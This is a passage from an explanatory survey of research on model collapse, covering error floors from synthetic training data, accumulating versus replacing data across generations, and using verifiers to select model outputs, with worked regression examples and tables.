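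Tests on simple two-dimensional data showed procedural error more clearly. Zhang and colleagues put ten kinds of generator through the same loop, with noise added. One of them, a diffusion model using a common sampling method called DDIM, produced a growing number of stray points far from anything in the real data. By the sixth generation, these made up 47% of its output in the region of the rare group. Truncating the sampling procedure cut the share to 12.5%, which showed that most of the problem came from a flaw in that one component, magnified by the loop.

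The failure rate was higher for rarer groups. The team tried 16 combinations in which bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real pictures and each generation had 16 to 76 real pictures. Even without added noise, the failure rate was above 20% in 15 of them. When bags made up 20% of the real pictures, the failure rate in runs with noise fell below 20% only with many more real pictures. In the version that failed 8% of the time, seven-eighths of every training set was real.

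## The case that a small share of synthetic data halts improvement

The loops described so far run for several generations, and most contain little or no real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) considers a single round of training on data that may be almost entirely real. It argues that if a fixed share of the training set is synthetic, the test error eventually stops falling, and adding more data of the same mixture won't lower it. According to the abstract, one synthetic example in a thousand is enough to cause this. The 2024 preprint gave 1%.

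Some researchers wouldn't describe such a plateau as collapse, since the model never gets worse. It would still matter to developers, who plan around scaling laws.

### A slightly wrong rule

The argument uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of d input features by a weight and adding up the results. The training set has n examples, of which a fraction p₁ are real and a fraction p₂ are synthetic. In the real examples, the answers follow a true rule plus random noise with variance σ². The synthetic examples have equally realistic inputs, but their answers follow a slightly different rule, as if an imperfect model had labelled them. The average squared difference between the two rules' answers is c². The learner picks the weights that best fit the whole set, treating real and synthetic examples alike. Its test error is the average squared gap between its answers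 and the true rule's answers on new inputs, which excludes unavoidable noise.

If the features are independent and equally scaled, and n and d are large with n greater than d, the formula is:

test error ≈ σ²r + p₂²c² + p₁p₂c²r, where r = d/(n − d)

The first term is the error from estimating d weights from n noisy answers. It would occur even if all the data were real, and doubling a large n roughly halves it. The last term arises because chance determines which inputs received synthetic answers, and in a small sample the wrong answers affect some features more than others. It also shrinks as n grows.

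The middle term doesn't depend on n. Suppose there is one feature, which the true rule multiplies by 2 and the synthetic rule by 3. With unlimited data the noise averages out, and the best single multiplier is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the data. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, that multiplier is 2.1, and more data from the same mixture bring the estimate closer to 2.1 rather than to 2. In general, the learner's rule is wrong by p₂ times the difference between the two rules, and squaring this gives p₂²c².

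With σ² and c² both equal to 1, the formula gives these test errors:

| Training examples per feature | Real data only | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00111 | 0.0111 |
| 10,000 | 0.000100 | 0.000201 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000100 | 0.000110 | 0.0100 |

When 10% of the data is synthetic, the error floor is 0.01, which training on real data alone reaches with about 100 examples per feature. At 1%, the floor is 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 real examples per feature. Because the formula squares the synthetic share, one synthetic example in a thousand leaves a floor of 0.000001, which takes a million. Any fixed share leaves a floor, so one in a thousand is not a special threshold. In practice, the floor matters only if a developer has enough data to get near it.

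Language models probably don't get very near the error floor when the share of synthetic data is small. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. Parameters are a poor stand-in for the features of a regression, but if we treat that ratio as 37 examples per feature, the floor would be less than half a percent of the ordinary estimation error with 1% synthetic data, and about a third of it with 10%.

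The floor doesn't depend on solving the regression exactly. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example and is closer to how developers train neural networks. They proved upper and lower bounds on the error of a model trained on a shuffled mixture. As the data grow, both bounds settle at a level proportional to the squared synthetic share times the squared mismatch.

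### What happens in larger models

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that synthetic data can do more damage to larger models. To represent model size, they compressed the d features into m random combinations and fitted weights to those, so a larger m means a larger model. Past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit every training example exactly, larger models may reduce the damage without removing it. But for a very large dataset, that threshold can be extremely high.

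A small model can't represent the finer details of the true rule or of the synthetic rule's errors, while a larger model learns both. Li and Zou derived formulas for this trade-off. As model size grows, the error from being too small falls, while the error caused by synthetic data rises towards its full value. Suppose the mismatch is spread across the features in the same way as the true signal, 10% of the data are synthetic, and the training set is unlimited. With typical values in their formula, ignoring constant factors, a model of size 10 has an error of 0.109, of which synthetic data cause 0.009. At size 1,000 the total is 0.011, of which they cause 0.010. The larger model's error is about ten times lower, but nearly all of it comes from the synthetic data. Larger models "amplify" collapse because they fall further behind what they could have achieved on clean data, though in this example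 they never become worse than smaller models.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, varying the network size and the data mixture. They also trained GPT-2-style language models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters on BabiStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They report that both sets of experiments agreed with the theory. But the largest language model was only about 1.6 times the size of the smallest, a narrow range for predicting how models a thousand times larger behave. BabiStories was also generated by a language model, Mixtral, so the "real" data in this test were simpler and more uniform than human writing.

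### Why reweighting leaves a floor

A developer might try to reduce the damage by giving synthetic examples less weight. If their total weight is α instead of their natural share p₂, the same averaging argument gives a floor of α²c². Cutting the weight from 10% to 1% lowers the floor a hundredfold, but any fixed weight above zero leaves a floor. The developer can remove it only by shrinking the weight towards zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to training on real data alone. This is why Dohmatob and colleagues say that simple adjustments can't generally solve the problem unless they remove almost all the synthetic data.

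Reweighting also requires knowing which examples are synthetic, and a developer who knew that could often do better by discarding them. In the regression with 1% synthetic data, discarding them works better once there are more than about a dozen examples per feature, because losing 1% of the data does less harm than the systematic error from keeping them.

Changing the order of the data works better. Li and Zou trained their model on all the synthetic examples first and then on all the real ones, and proved that this removes the error floor. In a shuffled mixture, synthetic examples pull the weights towards the wrong rule throughout training. If they all come first, they only determine where the second stage starts, and each real example then removes some of the remaining error. With a fixed synthetic share, the amount of real data grows with the dataset, so the error goes to zero.

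This removes the obstacle without making synthetic data a substitute for real data. In Li and Zou's bound, the error caused by noise still depends on the number of real examples, as it would without synthetic ones. The synthetic stage helps by giving the model a better start. They proved that it beats training on real data alone exactly when, after the same real-data stage, the synthetic start leaves less error than an untrained start would, including error from the randomness of a finite synthetic sample. Poor synthetic data can fail to meet this condition. The method also needs real and synthetic data to be separated, which they usually aren't in scraped web text.

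### How a missing tail changes the scaling law

The synthetic answers in the regression are wrong, but a model's output can also cause trouble by leaving things out. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, studied a learner that memorises facts and answers a question correctly only if it has seen the fact before. The facts follow Zipf's law, under which a few are common and a great many are rare. The fact of rank i appears in proportion to 1/i^β, where β is above 1, and a larger β means a thinner tail.

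With T real training examples, the error falls in proportion to 1/T^(1 − 1/β). If β is 1.5, that is one over the cube root of T, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. If the training data instead come from a model that produces only the 1,000 most common facts, the error cannot fall below about 2.4%, the share of questions about rarer facts. The plateau begins at around 1,000^1.5 examples, or about 32,000. Up to that point, synthetic data are almost as useful as real data, so an experiment with a small dataset could miss the problem.

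Rare facts can be lost through chance as well as through sampling settings, because a generator trained on T₀ examples won't have seen facts much rarer than one in T₀. The successor's error therefore has two parts, one that shrinks as the amount of synthetic data grows and one that depends only on T₀. Even with unlimited synthetic data, the successor's error stays at about the generator's own. This is unavoidable in this model because the facts are unrelated, so an unseen fact can't be inferred from others. Under the replace workflow, each generation adds the second part again, so the error grows linearly.

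Thinning the tail does less damage than cutting it. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.75 turns a β of 1.5 into 2 in the generated data. The error then falls as one over the fourth root of T instead of the cube root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of eight. (*A Tale of Tails* states the range for the new exponent the wrong way round, but its formula gives this slowdown.)

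Dohmatob and colleagues then mixed in some real data. For the memorising learner, any fixed real share, however small, eventually restores the original scaling law. If 2% of the examples are real and the rest lack everything beyond rank 1,000, the plateau lasts until there are about 1.6 million examples. After that, the error falls as if the learner had trained on the real 2% alone, so the developer needs about fifty times as many examples in total as with only real data.

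In the memorising model of *A Tale of Tails*, enough real data lets the learner recover, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* even a mostly real mixture has an error floor. The results differ because each question in the memorising model has one correct answer, and the synthetic data may omit answers but never give a wrong one, so real data can fill the gaps. In ordinary text, many words could come next, and a language model has to learn how probable each one is. If the synthetic share leaves out rare words, the mixture gives those words too little probability, however large it grows. *A Tale of Tails* acknowledges that its recovery result can't hold exactly in this case, because the distance between the mixed and real distributions sets a minimum on the error.

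The minimum can be very small when measured by average loss. Suppose a generator never produces the rare words that make up 5% of real text. If its output is half the training data, a perfect learner gives each of those words half the probability it should, but a perplexity of 34 would rise only to about 34.3. If its output were 1% of the training data, the change in perplexity would be too small to notice.

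Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They gave it the first 96 tokens of each of about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, had it write the next 32, and used those continuations for further fine-tuning. Their sampling settings slightly favoured likely words. The first synthetic dataset helped, but less than the original data, and the second was much less useful. Mixing 2% of the original data into each round greatly reduced the damage, and the loss levelled off before falling again, as the theory for the memorising learner predicts.

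They saw something similar in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. These networks learn new divisors in sudden bursts. Networks trained only on an earlier network's answers failed to learn some of the divisors that networks trained on correct answers did. Adding a small share of correct data again restored these skills after a delay.

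### Whether the mismatch stays fixed

The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* stays constant only if the mismatch c² does. The paper derives the floor by letting the amount of data grow without limit while the generator stays as wrong as it was at the start. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that this is unrealistic because models and filtering methods keep improving, so the synthetic text people post online gets better too. They describe this as a general trend and don't measure the mismatch.

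The regression shows how much the objection could matter. If the generator learned the rule from n₀ real examples and its only error comes from their limited number, its squared error c² is about σ²d/n₀. The floor then equals the ordinary estimation error when the new training set has n₀/p₂² examples. That is 10,000 times the size of the generator's training set at a 1% synthetic share, 100 times at 10%, and four times at 50%. Meta's training data grew about elevenfold from Llama 1 to Llama 3. If a generator trained like Llama 1 had supplied 10% of Llama 3's data, the floor would have been well below the estimation error. At 30%, the two would have been about equal. An appendix to *Strong Model Collapse* likewise shows c² shrinking as the generator improves.

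Repeated relabelling can also shrink the mismatch. After training on a mixture, a developer can replace the synthetic answers with the new model's answers and train again. Apart from sampling error, the error in the new answers is p₂ times the error in the old ones. If half the data are synthetic, the floor falls from 0.25c² after the first round to about 0.06c² after the second and 0.016c² after the third. *Strong Model Collapse* discusses this approach, called iterative mixing. The developer must know which answers are synthetic and keep a supply of real ones.

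Work on loops that receive new real data in every generation also lets the mismatch change. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when each generation gets equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62. In the simplest case, estimating an average, the long-run error is then about 62% of the error from using only the latest batch of real data, because the synthetic data carry information from earlier batches. Synthetic data help in this case as long as their weight is below two-thirds. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds that for models with more parameters than examples, real data should always have at least half the weight.

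These results weaken the claim of a permanent halt, but they don't show that the mismatch disappears in practice. More training data reduce the generator's statistical error, but not its approximation error or the effect of a low sampling temperature. Old synthetic text also stays on the web after better generators replace the ones that wrote it. For word-like data, *Model non-collapse* (2025) shows that if the real share of the data falls towards zero, however slowly, synthetic samples change the scaling law whatever method the learner uses. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that scaling laws may change, and say that researchers don't yet know how they would change under realistic conditions.

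### Mixtures at larger scale

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, is the largest direct test. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data. The real data were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral produced the synthetic data by either rewriting such pages or writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from them. For each mixture of real and synthetic data, they fitted a curve in which one part of the loss shrinks with more data and the other stays constant, so a lasting floor would appear in the constant part.

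At the larger data sizes, training sets that were one-third rewritten text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of degradation from rewritten text at any scale they consider foreseeable. The textbooks did worse. A one-third share beat web text alone once there were more than about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share lost to it. Kang and colleagues say the textbook mixtures follow the pattern collapse theory predicts. As the theory suggests, larger models tolerated high synthetic shares slightly less well, and the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture seemed to shrink slightly as models grew.

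Rewritten text probably helped partly because the web pages did not match the test perfectly. Kang and colleagues measured loss on fourteen collections of English text and on Wikipedia articles, which differ from an unfiltered web crawl. In the regression, by contrast, the real examples follow exactly the same rule as the test. Suppose the right multiplier is 2, the web data alone give 1.9 and the rewritten data alone give 2.2. A mixture that is one-third rewritten gives exactly 2, so the synthetic data improve the result even though they are further from the truth than the web data.

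A floor could still lie beyond the range that Kang and colleagues tested. They fitted their curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the predictions for 200 billion were off by only 0.41% on average. But they then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, forty times the length of their longest runs. The synthetic data also came from one round of generation, and the curves came from 1-billion-parameter models, far smaller than those developers now train on trillions of tokens.

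## The case that keeping real data prevents collapse

The worst results so far come from loops that throw away the real data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that throwing it away causes collapse. They proved for linear regression that if a developer keeps the original data and adds each generation's synthetic data to it, the error never passes a fixed limit, however many times the cycle repeats, even though the real share of the pool shrinks towards zero. They saw similar behaviour in several kinds of neural network.

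In the papers that make this case, "avoiding" collapse means only that the error stays within a limit. By this definition, a model can avoid collapse and still be permanently worse than one trained on the real data alone, and a constant error floor like the one in *Strong Model Collapse* would not count as collapse.

### Why the error levels off

The proof considers linear regression repeated over generations of models. The first model fits d weights to T real examples, whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then generates synthetic answers for the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model trains on those answers. The inputs stay the same in every generation.

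A model trained on noisy answers always learns the underlying rule with some random error. The vector eᵢ is the error that the noise in generation i would cause on its own. If the features are independent and equally scaled, the average squared size of each eᵢ is σ²d/(T − d − 1), which is also the test error of the first model.

In the replace setting, the second model estimates the first model's weights with error e₂, the third estimates the second's with error e₃, and so on. After n generations, the total error in the weights is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. These errors are independent, so their cross-products average to zero and only their squares add up. The expected squared error is therefore n times the first model's.

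Under accumulate, every batch has the same inputs, so the best fit to the whole pool is the average of the best fits to the separate batches. Suppose the pool holds n − 1 batches and the current model has weights w, which is the average of those n − 1 fits. A model fitted to the new batch alone would have weights w + eₙ. Averaging that with the earlier fits gives w + eₙ/n. The new miss enters the model divided by n, so its contribution to the squared error is divided by n². After n generations the expected error is the first model's error times

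1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however large n becomes.

With 100 features, 1,101 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The errors then develop as follows:

| Workflow | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | none |
| Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | 0.1 | 0.293 | 0.519 | none |
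| Accumulate | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

When synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, most of the error it adds comes early. The second generation alone accounts for almost 40% of all the error that the synthetic data will ever add.

The middle row is a control for the possibility that accumulate does better only because its later models train on more data. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe, who also wrote *Strong Model Collapse*, suggested this comparison to Gerstgrasser's group. Generation i trains on i times as many examples as the first, but all of them come from the latest model. The extra data divide each squared miss by i, whereas accumulate divides it by i². The squared misses therefore add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit but grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. More data slows the loss, but when the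 dataset grows by the same amount each generation, the error stays bounded only if the old data stay in the pool.

In this calculation the later models never beat the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* gives the general reason, which is that synthetic data descended from one fixed batch of real data can't contain more information about the source than that batch did. The paper compares this to bootstrapping, a statistical method that resamples a dataset to measure an estimate's uncertainty and also creates no new information.

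### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way by training language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data in this test were therefore the output of much larger models. In each generation, the researchers sampled a new dataset the size of the original from the latest model, either replaced the old data with it or added it to the pool, and trained a new model on the result. The table converts their test losses to perplexity.

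| Model | First generation | Accumulate, generation 4 | Replace with growing dataset, generation 4 | Replace, generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | not run | 15.2 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | not run | 12.4 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | not run | 9.3 |

These models sampled at a temperature of 1. The team also ran the smallest model at 0.3, which makes the text far more predictable. Under replace, its perplexity reached 337 by generation 4 and about 19,000 by generation 10. Under accumulate, it was 5.8 at generation 4, almost the same as at the higher temperature. Low-temperature text is very harmful when it is the only training data, but in this test a model could train on a good deal of it alongside the original stories without much harm.

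Perplexity fell when data accumulated, which the linear model doesn't predict. Longer training probably explains much of this. Each model went through its data once, so a pool four times as large meant four times as many updates. With only a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when the models made one pass through the data and by 0.12 when they made three, which suggests that accumulation helped most when the first model had trained least. The accumulating runs also lasted only a handful of generations, because each generation takes more compute than the last.

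The second test used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. The researchers started with 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules and ran eight generations. Under accumulate, the loss stayed roughly constant. Under replace, it rose sharply in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little, so replace didn't produce the steady worsening seen in the linear model.

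The least favourable result came from variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and learn to generate new images from random codes. The team trained them on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Under replace, the models ended up producing a single face. Under accumulate, quality held up much better, but the error still rose slowly with every generation. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. The models could still reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses, but they no longer tended to generate glasses in new faces. This loss from the tail of the distribution is the early collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described, and it occurred even though the training data still included every real photograph.

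Gerstgrasser and colleagues also reexamined the synthetic augmentation loop of Alemohammad's group, who had concluded that real data only delays the decline. They argue that the curves level off at a fairly low error. They acknowledge that an earlier study by Gonzalo Martínez and others fits less well. It found quick deterioration in accumulating loops with a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset, apparently when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held. The 1/n² argument depends on new batches making up a shrinking share of the pool, which doesn't happen when the pool triples every generation.

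### Other kinds of model

The Stanford statisticians Apratim Dey and David Donoho showed in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the π²/6 limit for linear regression also holds for a large class of standard statistical models. These include bell curves, models of counts and proportions, and logistic regression, which predicts categories. With large samples, the errors in all of them behave like random draws from a bell curve, so the arithmetic of the linear case also applies to them.

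Efficiency is the share of the real data that would give the same accuracy if a model trained on that share alone. Under replace, efficiency after G generations is 1/G. Under accumulate, it never falls below 6/π², or about 61%. If a developer starts with 100,000 real examples, the tenth model under replace is as accurate as one trained on 10,000 of them. Under accumulate, it is as accurate as one trained on about 64,500, and no later model falls below the equivalent of about 60,800.

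Dey and Donoho argue that the result is relevant to modern systems because the last layer of most language models is a form of logistic regression. But the proof takes the inputs to that layer as given, whereas a neural network learns them from the same contaminated data. When Dey and Donoho trained logistic models on features from image networks, the test loss still rose over the generations when data accumulated, though more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

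Kazdan and colleagues solved the bell curve case exactly, which allows a direct comparison with the theorem in *Nature*. Under replace, a typical run with 100 samples per generation loses about 1% of its variance each generation, until almost none is left. Under accumulate, the variance settles on average at sin(x)/x times its true value, where x is π divided by the square root of the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples, that is 98.4%, so the total loss over infinitely many generations is smaller than the loss from two generations under replace. With 10 samples, it is 84%. The squared error in the mean settles at 1.64% of the variance, compared with 1% for the first model, which again matches the π²/6 ratio to within rounding.

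They also repeated the *Nature* article's fine-tuning test with larger models, the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 collection. Over ten generations, loss on real data rose at all three sizes when each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when it was added to the earlier data. The smallest of these models is about sixteen times the size of the OPT-125m in the original experiment, and the largest is more than two hundred times its size, so the finding is not limited to very small models.

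### When the training budget is fixed

Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulate and subsample, which keeps each training set at a fixed size, on five tasks: estimating bell curves, estimating smooth densities from scattered points, linear regression, training on TinyStories and fine-tuning Gemma 2. In all five, the test loss was between those of the other two workflows. It rose slowly and in most cases levelled off, at a higher value than under accumulate.

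Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of the same workflow for a hundred generations. The error seemed to settle, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped growing or was still rising very slowly. For the simplest task, estimating an average from large samples, the calculation used above shows that it levels off. Each model now has its own sampling noise because it sees only part of the pool. That noise affects the model in full, but it reaches later models only through one batch in a growing pool, so its lasting effect shrinks as before. The squared error approaches (3 × π²/6 − 2) times the first model's, or about 2.9 times. A developer with a fixed budget would end up with a model about as accurate as one trained on a third of the original real data.

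Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the amount of real data matters more than its share of the mixture. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on 128 to 12,000 real examples combined with up to 40,000 synthetic ones. Both the amount and the share affected the loss, but the amount explained more of the variation (59% against 34%, each taken alone). With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding around a thousand synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and removing all the synthetic data could help more than doubling the real data. So although the harm stays bounded over many generations, it can be large enough in a single generation to matter to a developer.

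### Where accumulation can fail

Dey and Donoho's proof fixes the number of generations and lets the dataset grow without limit, so it doesn't show what happens when the loop runs for a very long time on a dataset of a given size. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) answers much of this question for maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. If the family of models meets certain conditions, then with high probability the distance between the latest parameters and the true ones stays at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per generation. This bound doesn't worsen as generations pass, provided that n grows at least as fast as roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of generations. Extending a run from a thousand generations to a million raises the required n at most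 sixteenfold.

The conditions resemble the ones statisticians have long used to prove that maximum likelihood works. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the same outcomes must be possible under every model in the family. The data must carry information about every parameter, and the log-probabilities must change smoothly as the parameters change.

Barzilai and Shamir then showed what can go wrong without smoothness. In their example, real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the family of models also contains distributions that put a little probability between 2 and 3 and concentrate part of it in a spike. The spike becomes enormously taller as the probability in that far region increases. The first model, trained on n real samples, is excellent and gives the far region a probability of only about one in 4n. But it then generates n samples, and there is a fixed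 chance, however large n is, that at least one falls in the far region. When that happens, the next round of maximum likelihood places the spike exactly on that sample, because the gain in probability there outweighs the loss on all the other data. The second model is badly wrong, even though its training set still contains every real sample.

Barzilai and Shamir built a second family in which collapse occurs for every sample size, after a number of generations that can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly with n. So collapse can still happen when a method learns well from real data and the real data stay in the pool. They call these families artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy the paper's conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. But they did not measure how smooth any large network is, so this remains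 a reasonable expectation.

The proofs also assume that the models' errors have no preferred direction, which seems more doubtful in practice. Suppose each round of generation also shifts the weights by the same small amount, b, as could happen if the developer always sampled at a low temperature or if the network had some persistent flaw. In the linear model, accumulation divides this shift by n in generation n, just as it does the random miss. But repeated shifts can't cancel out, so they total b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which has no limit. The total reaches 1.9b after ten generations, 4.2b after a hundred and 13b after a million. Under replace it would be 9b after ten generations and 99b after a hundred. Accumulation greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The slowly rising error on CelebA would fit this pattern, although a handful of generations is too few to tell whether the curve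 is about to flatten.

Privacy law may also prevent companies from keeping the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that the California Consumer Privacy Act lets users ask platforms to hold their personal information only for a limited time. A company that receives such requests has to rely on new real data, so the paper studies training loops that discard the old data.

### How much real data is enough

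An older approach than accumulate keeps the real share of the training data steady by training each model on the same real dataset plus synthetic data from the latest model only. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues analysed this loop in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). They asked whether a small deviation from the best model that the real data allow would grow or shrink from one generation to the next. It shrinks if

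λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

where λ is the weight of the synthetic data relative to the real, ε is the distance between that best model and the real distribution, and L and α describe how smooth and how sharply curved the training objective is. If the best model were perfect, λ would have to be below one half. The worse the model, the more real data the loop needs. New real data are not required.

A steady share of real data helps because it corrects part of the previous model's error in each generation. When estimating an average, for example, if real data make up two-thirds of each training set and the last model was off by 1, the next will be off by a third and the one after by a ninth, apart from new sampling noise. In the accumulate setting, old errors never fade, and the loop is stable only because new errors have less and less effect. The theorem guarantees stability only for models that start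 close enough to the best one, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that, for word-like data, the model stays within a fixed distance of its target once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. It measures that distance with the Fisher–Rao metric, which gives more weight to a given change in probability when the outcome is rare, so it detects damage to the tail that ordinary distances would barely show.

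In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) asked whether a developer could avoid collapse without keeping any real data. In their setup, each generation's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, but the dataset grows. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1, each generation adds an error of 1 divided by its sample size. If the first model trains on 100 real samples and later ones train on synthetic datasets of 200, 400, 800 and so on, the total error never exceeds 0.02, twice that of the first model. Growth only slightly faster than linear can also keep the error bounded, for example if generation t uses t^1.1 times the original number of samples.

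The dataset must grow faster when the estimates are biased. When Xu and colleagues added to the mean a small bias that shrank as the samples grew, the dataset had to grow faster than the square of the generation number. If it grew only as the square, the model would eventually drift away however much real data it had started with. Doing without real data therefore mainly takes more computing power, and the amount rises steeply if the generator has a consistent fault.

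On the web, new human text keeps appearing, mixed with model output, which matches neither of these arrangements. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for bell curves. Each generation adds a mix of real samples and samples from the latest model to a pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool without knowing which samples are real. For each generation, they calculated the newly added real data as a fraction of the whole pool. They found that the model converges on the real distribution if and only if the sum of these fractions over all generations is infinite.

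Any fixed real share in the new batches satisfies this condition, even one in a thousand. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the generator's quality fixed and finds an error floor. Here the generator improves along with the pool, so the floor disappears. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. Suppose all batches are the same size. If the real share in generation t is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of t, it is still 11% by generation 10,000, and the model converges. If it is 1 divided by the square root of t, it has fallen to 1% by then, and some of the model's error is permanent.

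Convergence can take a very long time, however. The error in the mean has two parts. New sampling noise falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. Old errors fade more slowly as the synthetic share of each batch grows, because the synthetic data repeats them and only the real data corrects them. If a share s of each batch is synthetic, the squared error left over from early generations falls in proportion to 1/N^(2(1 − s)). When s is below one half, this part shrinks faster than the sampling noise, and the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone. Above one half, the old errors dominate. The table shows how much the pool must grow to halve the squared error.

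| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 95% | about 1,000 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

When the synthetic share is high, the error also rises before it falls. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added 10 samples per generation, the error peaked 25% above the first model's when 90% of each batch was synthetic and 62% above when 99% was. With no new real data, it rose 74% and stayed there. Turgeman and Tirer proved that in this last case the error in the mean cannot exceed twice the first model's, so accumulating data limits the damage even after the supply of human data ends.

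Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, varying the share of synthetic pictures and not distinguishing them from real ones. Whenever training included some new real pictures, every later generation had a better FID score than the first model. With a quarter of each batch synthetic, the model improved at about the same pace as with real data alone, staying a constant distance behind. With no new real pictures it never improved, though the damage stayed bounded. At high synthetic shares, the improvement stopped after some generations, whereas the theory predicts that it continues slowly. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or the small model may be responsible. If so, better training would remove the plateau. But a persistent fault in the generator would also produce a plateau, and their proof does not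 cover that case because it assumes a model that can represent the real distribution exactly.

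## The case that checking the output makes the loop improve models

The defences described so far rely on real data that developers keep from the start or continue to collect. Some researchers argue that where the data came from matters less than whether anyone has checked them. A model's output mixes good and bad examples, and a successor trained mainly on the good ones can be better than the model that produced them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can keep scaling up with synthetic data if they have a decent verifier. The same five people had earlier written *A Tale of Tails*, which described how synthetic data damage scaling laws.

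Accumulating synthetic data adds no information about the source, but checking it can, because a verifier can accept or reject an answer based on something outside the loop, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a model answers questions correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 270 of the 300 right ones pass, along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The next model's training set then holds 340 answers, of which 79% are right. If the next model matches that accuracy exactly, a second round of generating and checking gives a set that is 97% right.

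The first model's odds of being right are 3 to 7. Each round multiplies them by 9, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so they become 27 to 7 and then 243 to 7. The improvement depends only on this ratio. A verifier that accepted 9% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would improve the model just as much, although the developer would have to generate ten times as many answers to fill the training set. If the two rates are equal, checking is no better than picking answers at random, and if the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the model gets worse.

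| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 30% | 46% | 63% | 93% |
| 55% | 50% | 32% | 34% | 41% |
| 45% | 50% | 28% | 26% | 20% |

Checking can't add an answer that the model never produces, because odds of zero stay zero whatever the ratio. Average accuracy can hide this problem. If the model gets every question right 30% of the time, the verifier can find right answers to all of them. If instead it always gets the same 30% of questions right and always fails the other 70%, the accepted set is still 79% right, but only because it contains fewer of the hard questions. The next model would learn the same wrong answers to those and would still get 30% of all questions right, unless something it learned from the easy questions carried over to the hard ones.

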